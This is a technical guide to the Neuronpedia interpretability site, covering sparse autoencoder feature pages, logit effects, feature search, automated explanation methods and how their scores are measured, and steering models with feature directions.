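# Using Neuronpedia: feature pages, search, automated explanations, steering and the API

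## Finding a feature and reading its page

Neuronpedia is a free, open-source website for studying the internals of language models. It records which parts of a model respond to which texts, and it runs many of the models live, so researchers can test ideas in a browser without owning a graphics processor. Most of its users work in interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's output from the numbers the network computes along the way. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site in 2023. Neuronpedia lists Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Anthropic among its supporters.

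Neuronpedia started as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and then became a game. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) describes its pixel art, leaderboards and item shop. Players wrote short explanations of what a neuron responds to, and language models scored them. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. But the game addressed only one part of one research question. In early 2024, with the interpretability researcher Joseph Bloom setting the direction, Lin shut it down and turned the site into a research platform.

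When Lin made the code and data public in March 2025, the collection held about four terabytes from 11 models, with over 50 million explanations. It has since passed five terabytes, and its search covers 50 million features and other vectors. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million neurons in 10 models and more than 36,000 attention heads in 37. Posts on the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, describe the newer tools: Circuit Tracer in June 2025, then the Assistant Axis, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens between January and July 2026.

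### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The 2024 change also shifted the site's focus from neurons to features. A common view at the time was that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit to label. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide features as an alternative unit.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token. That vector is an activation. An SAE is a small separate network that takes one activation, x, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a suite of SAEs for Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models, write the two halves of the network like this:

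f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list of numbers, f(x), nearly all of them zero. Each position in the list belongs to one feature, and the number there is how strongly that feature fires. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each strength by the feature's direction, d_i, a column of the matrix W_dec, and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of the original activation.

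Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the number of features in use. The function σ, which sets inactive features to zero, varies between SAE designs. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero when its value is below a threshold learned for that feature. A TopK SAE keeps the K highest values at each token and sets the rest to zero.

A feature's encoder determines when it fires, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction. The training objective doesn't reward a feature for being meaningful to people, so readers use the feature page to judge whether it is.

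### The parts of a feature page

A feature's address consists of the model, the source and an index number. In gemma-2-2b/12-gemmascope-res-16k/6451, the model is Gemma 2 2B. The source name specifies layer 12, the Gemma Scope suite, the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) and a width of roughly 16,000 features. The index, 6451, is only a position in that source's list, so feature 6451 in another source is unrelated.

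Older sources carry their maker's initials instead, as in 9-res-jb, Joseph Bloom's SAE for layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. Neuronpedia groups sources into sets, which apply one method to the same part of a model at different layers, and groups sets into releases, which usually accompany a paper (*Sparse Autoencoder*). This grouping affects search, because one of the searches covers a whole set and another covers only a single source.

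The configuration box on Neuronpedia's page for feature 6451 shows which SAE the feature belongs to. Lieberum and colleagues published several SAEs for each location, differing in sparsity, and this one averages 82 active features per token. A neighbouring version from the same layer will have a different feature at position 6451.

The explanation at the top of the page is a short label, "numerical data related to scoring or evaluation metrics". GPT-4o mini wrote it from texts on which the feature fired (the next section covers how such labels are produced and how far to trust them). A feature page normally also shows the top activating texts, with the strength of activation at each token. These come from a fixed sample, here 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each (about 4.7 million tokens in total) from the Pile, a public collection of text.

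Activation density is the share of those tokens on which the feature fires. For feature 6451, it is 0.044%, or roughly 2,100 tokens. In a source with 16,384 features, of which 82 are active on a typical token, the mean density is 0.5%, so this feature fires about one-eleventh as often as the average feature. A low density is consistent with a specific subject, but a narrow label is suspect if the density is several per cent or more.

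Both figures depend on the sample of text. A feature that needs more than 128 tokens of context before it fires will look rarer than it is. Samples also differ between sources. For a chat version of Gemma 3, Neuronpedia used 238,145 passages of 512 tokens taken from conversations. A difference in density between two such sources may therefore come partly from the texts.

The top of the activation list shows only the feature's strongest activations. If the page showed fifty passages with one active token in each, it would cover about one in forty of the tokens on which feature 6451 fires. The weaker activations can follow a looser pattern, or none that a person can name. The most convenient remedy is Neuronpedia's live test box, which runs any text the user types through the model and shows the feature's activation at each token.

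Useful texts for testing the label on feature 6451 separate numbers from scoring. The first is a mark out of ten, the second is a bus timetable, which has numbers but no scoring, and the third is a judge's verdict in words alone. The label is too narrow if the feature activates on the timetable, and the word "numerical" is wrong if it activates on the verdict.

The page also lists the features whose directions are closest to this one's by cosine similarity. This list is useful because wide SAEs tend to split one general feature into several specialised ones, and the neighbours may represent other parts of the same concept. Steering, which changes the model's output by pushing its activations along the feature's direction, starts from the same page and has its own section below.

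### Logit effects

The remaining lists on the page concern the output side. A model's last step multiplies its final activation by the unembedding matrix, W_U, to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Neuronpedia applies that matrix to the feature's direction alone:

logit effects = W_U d_i

The result has one number per vocabulary token, and the page lists the ten highest and the ten lowest. For feature 6451, the highest are all forms of "score", from "scores" at 1.57, followed by "Scores", "score" and "scored", to the fragment "Scor" at 1.21. The lowest run from −0.80 to −0.69 and include "isnan", "Hyde" and a Welsh word. They have no visible theme, which is common for the negative list.

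These numbers are the feature's direct effect on each token's logit per unit of activation. Models exponentiate logits to get probabilities, so doubling a feature's activation squares the factor by which it directly multiplies the odds between two tokens. Weak activations are harder to interpret than strong ones, perhaps partly because their direct effect on the output is far smaller.

The two sides of feature 6451 agree fairly well: it seems to fire on text about scoring, and it promotes the word "score". This agreement is useful evidence because the two lists come from different parts of the SAE, but the lists often disagree. For example, Neuronpedia has a feature labeled as being about technical descriptions of user interfaces, but its most promoted tokens are "typical", "example", "sample" and "örnek", which is Turkish for "example". The feature may fire in software manuals just before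 an example comes up, or the label may describe where the top texts happened to come from, and you can't tell which from the page alone.

A larger problem is that the multiplication skips the rest of the model. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and the thirteen after layer 12 can amplify what the feature adds, cancel it, or use it for something other than predicting a particular word. Researchers call this shortcut the logit lens. It is most reliable near the last layer and least reliable in early layers, so an incoherent list of tokens on an early-layer page is poor evidence that the feature is meaningless.

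Newer methods try to account for the later layers that the plain logit lens skips. *Query Lens*, a 2026 paper, also counts a feature's indirect effects through later parts of the model, and uses the encoder side to find the inputs that activate the feature. It reports coherent sets of tokens for features that had been unreadable. Other lenses, such as the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, learn from a body of text how to carry an intermediate state forward to the output before decoding it. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) points out that the text used for fitting can itself shape which tokens come out. The plain logit lens needs no fitting and takes little compute, even for millions of features.

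### Three ways to search

All of this assumes that the researcher already has an index number. Neuronpedia offers three searches for getting one, and they answer different needs.

**Search by explanation** ranks the stored labels by how close they are in meaning to the user's query, so a query can match a label that shares no words with it. On Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B* page, the user can search everything or only a release, a model or chosen sources. This search suits someone who has a concept in mind but no particular text, or who wants to know which models have a feature for that concept.

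Label search checks only the labels, not the model itself, so a query about user interfaces can return the feature that promotes "example". Other labels are too vague to find, such as the one Neuronpedia stores for a feature of Llama 3.1 8B, "important concepts and terms related to key factors or elements in various contexts". An empty result therefore shows only that no label matches, and the model may still have the feature.

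**Search by inference** runs a text through the model and ranks the features that fire, optionally across all the layers of a set. Neuronpedia's example is a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations*, run through GPT-2 Small with Bloom's twelve SAEs. By default, the features with the strongest activations come first. Selecting the tokens of the title re-ranks the results by the sum of activations on those tokens, and ticking layers 2 and 4 limits the results to those layers.

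The feature at the top of the re-ranked list activates on "Great", which is little help to someone looking for the novel. The ranking sums activations over two words, so a strong response to one common word can put a feature first. Users can discover this only by opening the feature page. The search suits researchers who want to follow one passage through a model's layers. It is not available everywhere. Neuronpedia's *Gated SAE for Llama3-8B-Instruct* page, for example, has no live inference, and users have to ask the team for it.

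**TopK search by token**, added in April 2025, lists the strongest features for each token in a text. (The name is unrelated to TopK SAEs.) Hovering over a feature highlights the tokens on which it fired. Lin (2025) explains in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* that people interested in specific tokens had been filtering the older search's results by hand. In Lin's demonstration on a text about the Magna Carta, the leading feature fired on 14 tokens and had a label about historical references. The main restriction is that the search handles one source at a time, so it suits analyzing a passage at a single layer.

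Both text searches are hampered by features that fire almost everywhere. Lieberum and colleagues counted how often each feature fired over 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Features in wider SAEs generally fired less often, but a cluster of extremely frequent ones remained. TopK search by token is especially affected because it ranks features by the number of tokens on which they fired by default, so a feature that is always on comes first for any text. The density threshold slider hides such features, but setting it too low also hides general features that the user may want. Lin raised it when looking for a feature that covers a whole class of words.

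A second switch hides the marker that many models place at the beginning of a text, where activations can be high enough to obscure all the others. For Gemma Scope, activations on this marker are also worth ignoring because Lieberum and colleagues excluded them from training, so the SAE never learned to reconstruct them.

Neuronpedia saves the results of both text searches, so users can reopen them immediately from a link. Only people with the link can see them. Neuronpedia does not save one-off activation tests on a feature page, so anyone relying on those needs to keep a copy of the text and the values.

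### Features that fail to fire

Searches and top activating texts show where a feature fired, but not where it should have fired and didn't. A feature with thirty clean examples of harmful requests may therefore still miss others. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested whether features with clean examples can be relied on as detectors.

To measure a feature's sensitivity, GPT-4.1 mini was given 15 short passages on which the feature fired and asked to write ten new passages of the same kind. Ten of the 15 came from the top of the feature's activation range, and the other five were sampled with more weight on stronger activations. The prompt did not include the feature's label, so a bad label could not affect the result. Sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which the feature fires.

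Their main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on the same layer of the same model as feature 6451. They drew 10,000 features at random and dropped those that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples or stopped firing once the researchers shortened the passages, which left 2,061. Most of these did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

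Six per cent is still many features in an SAE of that size. Finding 82 among 10,000 sampled features corresponds to more than 8,000 across the SAE with convincing pages and poor coverage, before counting any that the filters removed. Readers can't reliably identify these features from their pages, because sensitivity had almost no correlation with how often a feature fires (−0.06) and only a modest one with the interpretability score (0.24).

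To check whether the language model had written bad imitations, human raters judged 102 passages without knowing where each came from. They called 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, and said the same of 83% of the real examples. Because the gap is small, most of the failures can be attributed to the features. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" fails to activate because a more specific one such as "algebra" activates instead.

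Average sensitivity was lower in the wider SAEs. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 in the Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. The filters removed 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger, so the comparison covers only the better features at each size.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, looked for the cause in TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, using paraphrases instead of new texts. They varied the width and K separately. Width had little effect, but raising K from 32 to 128 cut the sensitivity of rarer features from 0.645 to 0.497, even though reconstruction improved. This appears to conflict with Tian and colleagues' finding that, at a fixed width, SAEs with more active features were on average *more* sensitive. The results may differ because the two teams studied different populations.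 Huang and colleagues count a feature as rare if it is active on between 0.5% and 5% of tokens, so feature 6451, at 0.044%, is too rare to be included in their averages.

Their account of the mechanism helps in reading any page built on a TopK SAE. In these SAEs, a feature is active at a token only if it outranks its competitors, so rewording the text can change which features near the cutoff are active. Under paraphrase, 94.1% of the active features closest to the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. The top activating texts on a feature page show the feature well above the cutoff, so they are the examples least likely to reveal this sensitivity to wording.

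A researcher can run a crude version of the test by hand by writing ten new sentences that fit the pattern and entering them in the live test box. Ten sentences are enough to catch a feature that almost never generalises, but too few to show that a feature reliably detects the pattern. A feature that fires on seven of them could have a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

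## Judging an automated explanation

Language models wrote nearly all of Neuronpedia's explanations, and presumably nobody has read most of them. Each explanation is therefore a guess, and its quality depends on what the prompt contained, which model wrote the explanation and whether anyone tested it.

### How a language model writes a label

To explain a feature, a program first picks the feature's top activating texts. Neuronpedia's own methods cut each text to 24 tokens around the strongest activation. The program puts these windows into a fixed prompt, adds any other data the method requires, and sends the prompt to a language model, the explainer. Neuronpedia stores the answer as a label, with the names of the method and the explainer. For example, the label "references to cats" on the page for one Pythia-70M feature carries the note "oai_token-act-pair · gpt-4o-mini". A feature can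 have several labels, and users can add another by picking a method and a model in the New Auto-Interp menu on its page.

Apparently nothing checks that the explainer model's answer is a label. For one feature of Gemma 3 27B, the stored explanation is hundreds of words of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's unfinished working notes. The notes appear among the recent labels on Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* page and repeat the prompt's rules, which required the explainer to answer in 3 to 20 words, find a pattern instead of listing tokens, and leave out filler such as "words related to". For another feature from the same source, the same model answered "Shakiness, Shakuntala, Shakadang, Shakshuka, Shakira", where a person would probably have written "words starting with Shak".

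### Choosing a method

| Method | What the prompt contains | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| oai_token-act-pair | Texts as lists of tokens, with the activation at each token | The pattern may depend on the wording of a whole passage |
| np_max-act | 24-token windows and the most strongly activating tokens | You want a label for the inputs only |
| np_max-act-logits | 24-token windows, the most strongly activating tokens, the tokens that follow them, and the ten most promoted tokens | Later layers, and features that predict a particular word |
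| np_acts-logits-general | The same data as np_max-act-logits, with fewer instructions and examples | The explainer is Gemini 2.0 Flash or better |

The oldest method comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which OpenAI published in 2023. Lin adapted it to newer models. The method leaves out the logit effects, so in May 2025 Neuronpedia added a variant, np_token-act-pair-logits, that includes them and prompts the model for shorter answers.

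Including the logit effects makes it harder to check a label independently. Comparing a label with the promoted tokens is a much weaker test if the explainer was given those tokens. The tokens can also mislead the explainer in early layers, where the logit lens is least reliable. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried giving explainers extra information, including promoted tokens. Scores did not improve significantly, and the explainers tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels. But those scores measured only how well a label predicts where a feature fires, not how well it describes the feature's output.

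In late 2025 Neuronpedia relabelled many Gemma Scope features with a new general explainer. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* lists layers 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 of Gemma 2 2B, but not layer 12, which contains feature 6451. A label search across the whole model therefore compares labels produced by different prompts, and a feature can rank lower just because its label is older and wordier.

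### Three relabelled features

*Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced np_max-act-logits using three features of Gemma 2 2B as examples. The features come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but are trained to predict a layer's output from its input.

Feature 5943 in 21-gemmascope-transcoder-16k had the label "a mix of location names, political words, and parts of code", which the new method changed to "cities". Neuronpedia's page for the feature lists Gemini 2.0 Flash as the model that wrote both labels, so the new prompt probably caused the change. The tokens the feature promotes most are all cities, and the old prompt didn't include them. "Cities" therefore describes what the feature promotes. The old label is clumsy but may fairly describe the texts that activate the feature, and someone who tests "cities" by typing in city names could get no activation.

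With the old method, both Gemini 2.0 Flash and the stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet described feature 14110 in 20-gemmascope-transcoder-16k as citation numbers. A new prompt corrected the label by listing the token that comes right after each top activating token, which was "8" in every case. Lin gives the new label as "say 8", and Neuronpedia's page has "say number 8".

"Say 8" is still a stronger explanation than the evidence supports. In the texts, the feature fires just before an 8, but this doesn't show that it makes the model write one, and Lin notes that the promoted tokens are unrelated to the number. The feature might promote "8" indirectly, through the five layers after it, or it might only detect places where an 8 is likely. Steering can help distinguish these possibilities.

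For feature 11060 in 21-gemmascope-transcoder-16k, the old method produced a 23-word explanation that was partly inaccurate, and the new method produced "sounds". The improvement here is mainly legibility, since short labels are quick to read and fit into crowded displays.

Lin concedes that the new method may do worse on subtle patterns that run over longer texts, because its explanations are meant to be brief and it relies heavily on lists of single tokens. Lin had not found an example of this by June 2025, but the 24-token window makes some misses unavoidable. If a feature depends on something fifty tokens earlier, the prompt won't include it.

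A short label can also hide a failed explanation. For feature 11785 in layer 22's transcoder, the old label begins "a variety of different kinds of parenthetical or mathematical references" and goes on to farming, titles and the word "angel", so it is obvious that the label doesn't describe a clear concept. The new label on Neuronpedia's page, "Code and numbers", looks clearer but may be no more accurate.

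The label also depends on which model writes it. For feature 1 in 0-gemmascope-res-16k, Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* page lists "con" from Gemini 2.0 Flash and "science/tech" from GPT-4.1 nano. The text beside both labels contains the phrase "study population was non-consecutively included". "Con" matches part of the word "non-consecutively", while "science/tech" matches the subject of the phrase.

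Such disagreements are a warning sign that is easy to check for. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats several explainers like independent human coders and takes agreement between them as evidence that a label is reliable. When labels fail, it separates the explainer's mistakes (missing a shared word fragment, or a shared topic or tone) from cases in which the feature fires on texts with no coherent pattern. Explainers can share biases, which makes agreement weaker evidence than it looks, so *DECODE* combines it with several kinds of score.

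### Scoring a label

OpenAI's 2023 method scores a label by simulation. A language model reads the label but not the real activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron or feature will fire at each token of some test texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations, â, and the real ones, a:

score = cov(a, â) / (σ_a σ_â)

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real values, and 0 means no linear relation. OpenAI had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Just over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

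Lin noticed a flaw in this score while Neuronpedia was still a game. Suppose a neuron fires on "cat" in "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat". The best explanation is "cat with a color before it", but "the word 'cat'" often scored higher. The test texts rarely include a cat without a colour, so the broader explanation's mistakes on such cases rarely lower its score. The game used this score to compare players with GPT-4, so a player who noticed the colours could score lower than one who hadn't. Players also voted on explanations and verified each other's, but when the game launched Lin had not yet connected their judgements to the scores.

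EleutherAI treats a label as a classifier. A good label should pick out most of the texts that activate the feature (high recall) and few of those that don't (high precision). In EleutherAI's detection test, a language model reads the label and predicts which of several passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the label.

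Neuronpedia offers fuzzing as a score type called eleuther_fuzz. According to Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page, the test uses 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and 100 non-activating passages with random tokens marked. The score is the mean of two rates:

score = ½ (TP/P + TN/N)

P is the number of activating passages, and TP is how many of them the model accepts. N is the number of non-activating passages, and TN is how many of them it rejects. If the model accepts 80 of 100 activating passages and rejects 70 of 100 non-activating passages, the score is ½ (0.80 + 0.70) = 0.75. Guessing scores 0.5 on average. Accepting every passage also scores 0.5, because the two rates are then 1 and 0.

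With 200 passages, sampling error alone gives that 0.75 a range of about 0.69 to 0.81. Many stored scores use far fewer passages. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports that a stored fuzzing run for GPT-2 Small on Neuronpedia has 20 activating passages and five non-activating ones, so one wrong answer on a non-activating passage changes the score by 0.1.

Fuzzing doesn't solve the cat problem either. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that most features fire in less than 0.1% of the data, so randomly chosen non-activating passages almost never contain near misses. A label can therefore score well even if it was never tested on them.

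### How far to trust a score

Paulo and colleagues (ICML 2025) compared automated scores with human ratings of 81 labels over 700 passages. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with the ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. These correlations are high enough to sort labels roughly, but a fair number will be ranked too high or too low.

They also found that labels based on top activating texts tend to be too narrow. For one feature of Gemma 2 9B, the top examples produced a label about buffers as things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole activation range added "buff" and "Buffy", and the fuzzing score rose from 0.80 to 0.95. For another feature, the top examples produced a label about food that scored 0.89, but random examples from the wider range produced a vague remark about grammar that scored 0.57. Neuronpedia's own methods use top activating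 texts, so their labels are more likely to be too narrow than too vague.

Fuzzing and detection scores sometimes differ, and the difference helps show what is wrong with a label. One label, beginning "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It identified the right kind of token but was too vague about the contexts where the feature fires.

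van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, asked whether a feature keeps its score when an arbitrary part of the process changes. They scored about 250 features per experiment in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and calculated the intraclass correlation:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. They count values above 0.75 as good and values below 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives the Pythia result first, then the Apertus result.

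| Score | Label reworded | Different explainer | New random examples | Different body of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.57 / 0.44 | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.03 / 0.16 |
| Detection | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.15 / 0.41 |
| Fuzzing | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.35 / 0.16 | 0.08 / 0.02 |

Rewording a label without changing its meaning should barely affect its score. Simulation and detection pass this test, but fuzzing fails it. All three give unstable scores when the random examples change. With simulation or detection, the ten best features on one random draw of examples overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. The ICC exaggerates the problem if most features are about equally good, because their scores then vary little from one feature to another. Still, fuzzing can agree with human opinion across a varied set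 of labels and be too noisy to choose between two similar ones, which is the choice someone comparing labels on a feature page would want it to help with.

Chen found a different problem in the 1,001 stored runs for 500 random GPT-2 Small features. The software had cropped each activating passage around its peak, so the strongest activation was on the middle token in 91.3% of these passages. A rule that ignores the label and answers yes whenever the middle token has a mark scored 0.979, while the language models that read the label averaged 0.838.

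Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the code. If the marks in non-activating passages were in random places instead, the middle-token rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. But a rule that only counts the marks, regardless of their positions, scored 0.969. There is little sign that the language models used the middle-token shortcut, though Chen could not rule out that they used the number of marks. Chen also tested another scoring model on 49 features. Its scores were lower on passages without the position clue, but those passages were also longer and activated the feature less often, so the missing clue may not be the cause. The features' ranking by score stayed broadly similar. A stored score of 0.84 is therefore not in itself evidence of a good label, and it makes sense to compare it only with scores from the same process.

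A low score can mean that the label is bad or that the feature has no pattern to describe. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested features without using labels. For each feature, they looked at five passages, four of which activated it, and tried to pick out the one that didn't. On 105 features from a small model, SmolLM2 135M, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on the same task had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. The two researchers were the only human raters, so the exact figures may not carry over to other people. But if about one feature in seven has no visible pattern, an explainer that must always produce a label will give those features labels with no basis.

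### Checking a label by hand

Most labels have no score. Both labels for feature 11785 are marked "No Scores", and Chen went through the first 1,200 features of a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 20 and found a stored fuzzing run for only 12. A manual check takes a few minutes and can include the near misses that the automated tests leave out.

The first step in judging a label is to ignore it, read past the top texts in the activation list to the weaker examples, and write your own description of what the passages share. If you can't find anything they share, a better label is unlikely to help.

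The next step is to write counterexamples that separate the possible labels. For example, Neuronpedia's page for feature 13593 in 20-gemmascope-res-16k shows two labels generated with np_acts-logits-general, "Location followed by a dash" from Gemini 2.0 Flash and "cities and associated entities" from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Three short texts are enough to begin with: "PARIS — The minister resigned", "She moved to Paris in March" and "Tuesday — The minister resigned".

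It helps to compare each text's activations in the live test box with those of the top examples, since a barely positive value is weak support for the explanation. Anyone who runs the SAE on their own computer can get very different activations if they leave out the marker that begins a text. When Chen left it out for GPT-2 Small, the median correlation with Neuronpedia's activations was 0.08, compared with 0.98 when it was included.

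If feature 13593 fires only on the text that opens with "PARIS —", the label about a dash is better. If it fires on both mentions of Paris but not on "Tuesday —", the label about cities is better. If it fires on "PARIS —" and "Tuesday —" but not on the sentence about moving, both labels are wrong, and the next test is a dash in the middle of a sentence.

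## Steering a model with a feature

Steering tests how a feature affects the model's output, whereas the live test box only shows which texts make the feature fire. While the model writes, Neuronpedia adds the feature's direction to the activations at the feature's layer. The effect of feature 14110, labelled "say number 8", is still an open question, but if the label is right, steering with it should make more 8s appear. The best-known example of steering is Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demo in which Anthropic strengthened one feature until its model kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

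### Running a comparison

In the procedure described in Neuronpedia's *Steering*, the user first chooses a model, which must have live inference. The user then picks a preset, searches for features by explanation, or adds a feature by its source and index. Each feature has a strength slider, with positive values adding the feature and negative values subtracting it. When the user sends a message, the default model replies on the left and the steered model on the right. The Share button saves the chat and creates a link to it. Feature pages also have a Steer button next to the test box.

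Temperature and seed, both advanced settings, affect how to interpret differences between the steered and unsteered replies. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so any differences should come from steering. At higher temperatures, it samples at random, and the seed makes a run repeatable. But a shared seed doesn't keep the two replies aligned, because once steering changes one token, the model is continuing a different text in each.

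The presence penalty lowers the probability of tokens the model has already written. It can make a steered reply more readable, but it can also hide repetition, which is the clearest sign that the steering strength is too high. It is therefore best left at 0 during testing. A low token limit can also hide repetition by ending the reply before a loop starts.

Strength Multiple multiplies the strengths of all the selected features, which scales their combined effect up or down while keeping their relative strengths the same. Steer Special Tokens extends steering to the tokens that mark the start of a text or a speaker's turn. Later tokens can attend to these markers, so ticking the box alone may change the result.

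### Three steering methods

Neuronpedia's documentation describes its three methods in words, but they can also be written as formulas. In these formulas, h is the activation, v is a direction of length 1 and s is the strength. The dot product h·v is the component of h along v.

| Method | New activation | Example with h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0) | Strength that changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Additive (the default) | h + s v | s = 5 gives (8, 4) | 0 |
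| Orthogonal Decomp | h + (s − 1)(h·v) v | s = 2 gives (6, 4) | 1 |
| Projection Cap | h − max(0, h·v − s) v | s = 1 gives (1, 4) | 3 or more |

The same slider value therefore has different effects under different methods. A strength of 0 leaves the activation unchanged under Simple Additive but removes its whole component along the feature under Orthogonal Decomp, giving (0, 4). A negative strength under Simple Additive subtracts a fixed amount, which can be larger than that component. For example, adding −5 gives (−2, 4), which has a negative component along the feature.

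Orthogonal Decomp only scales the activation's existing component along the feature's direction. It leaves (0, 4) unchanged at any strength, and at strength 2 it turns (−3, 4) into (−6, 4), which pushes the model further from the concept. It suits questions about a concept already in the text, while Simple Additive can introduce a new one.

Projection Cap acts only when the component exceeds the limit. Neuronpedia uses it for the Assistant Axis, a direction that tracks how far a model has drifted from its usual assistant persona. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) present a demo that shows a capped Llama 70B beside the default model. They describe the capped model as less prone to harmful or sycophantic replies, though still breakable, and invite users to attack it with their own chats. To set a minimum instead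 of a maximum with the same formula, the user can reverse the signs of both the direction and the limit.

The length of the vector also matters. The documentation defines the default method as adding strength × vector and mentions no rescaling, so a vector of length 2 at strength 5 would add a vector of length 10. steerkit, a separate Python library, also adds the vector as supplied, though it rescales the direction to length 1 when it scales or removes a component. Anyone who needs the exact arithmetic can check the code of interp-engine, the open-source software that now runs Neuronpedia's steering (Lin, 2026, *Introducing*).

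Research papers often use a fourth method, clamping, which sets a feature's activation to a chosen value. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a simple version that edits the feature's strength inside the SAE, decodes the result and substitutes it for the model's activation. This also replaces everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, avoid that by adding the reconstruction error back. The unedited parts then cancel, leaving:

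h' = h + (α − f_i) d_i

Here f_i is the feature's current activation, α is the target and d_i is the feature's decoder direction. If the feature is inactive, clamping it to α has the same effect as Simple Additive with strength α. If it is already active, clamping adds less, so the total doesn't build up as the model generates more text about the concept.

### An example request

The documentation includes a Python request that does the same thing. The example steers Gemma 2 2B with feature 3124 from 20-gemmascope-res-16k as the model continues the prompt "The most iconic structure on Earth is". It uses the Simple Additive method with a strength of 38.5, a multiplier of 4, a temperature of 0.5, a seed of 16 and a limit of 48 tokens for the reply. The response contains both the default and the steered text.

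The request identifies the feature only by number, so before running it, a user should open gemma-2-2b/20-gemmascope-res-16k/3124, read the top activating texts and write down what they expect the steered reply to contain. Without a prediction, a user can easily connect almost any odd reply to almost any label.

The effective strength is 38.5 × 4 = 154, so the request adds 154 times the feature's direction. The effect of that strength depends on the length of the model's activations at that layer, which varies greatly between models. Jørgensen and Hansen tried strengths from 100 to 575 on the larger Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, activations at layer 15 have a typical length of about 15, so a strength of 154 would overwhelm them.

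### How steering fails

If the strength is too low, the steered and unsteered replies are the same or differ only in wording, and if it is too high, the steered model repeats itself or writes nonsense. The range in between can be narrow, and it depends on the prompt. For example, feature 21576 at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct activates on mentions of the Eiffel Tower. At strength 8, the model answers "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, and at strength 11 it produces repetitive gibberish. But when the user asks for business ideas, strength 8 has no obvious effect and strength 11 makes the model mention the tower.

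The best overall steering strength for that feature is roughly half the typical length of an activation at its layer, or about twice the feature's highest recorded activation of 4.77. This result comes from one feature in one model, so it is only a starting point for others.

The small example above helps explain the nonsense. Models rescale activations before each layer reads them, so the effect of each part depends on its size relative to the whole. In (3, 4), the second number is 80% of the vector's length. Adding 5 along the first direction reduces this to 45%, and adding 50 instead reduces it to 8%. The later layers then receive little except the feature, at every token.

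Holding the activation's length constant doesn't solve this. *A geometric account of activation steering through angle* (2026) compares two methods that turn the activation to the same angle but leave it with different lengths. At high strengths, the spherical method, which preserves length, damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text much more than the linear method did.

A steered reply can also be fluent without matching the feature's label. Jørgensen and Hansen steered with a feature labelled "equipment" and asked for ways to make holidays more eco-friendly. The model recommended wearing comfortable old shoes. This suggests that the feature's effect is narrower than its label, and steering on other prompts could test that.

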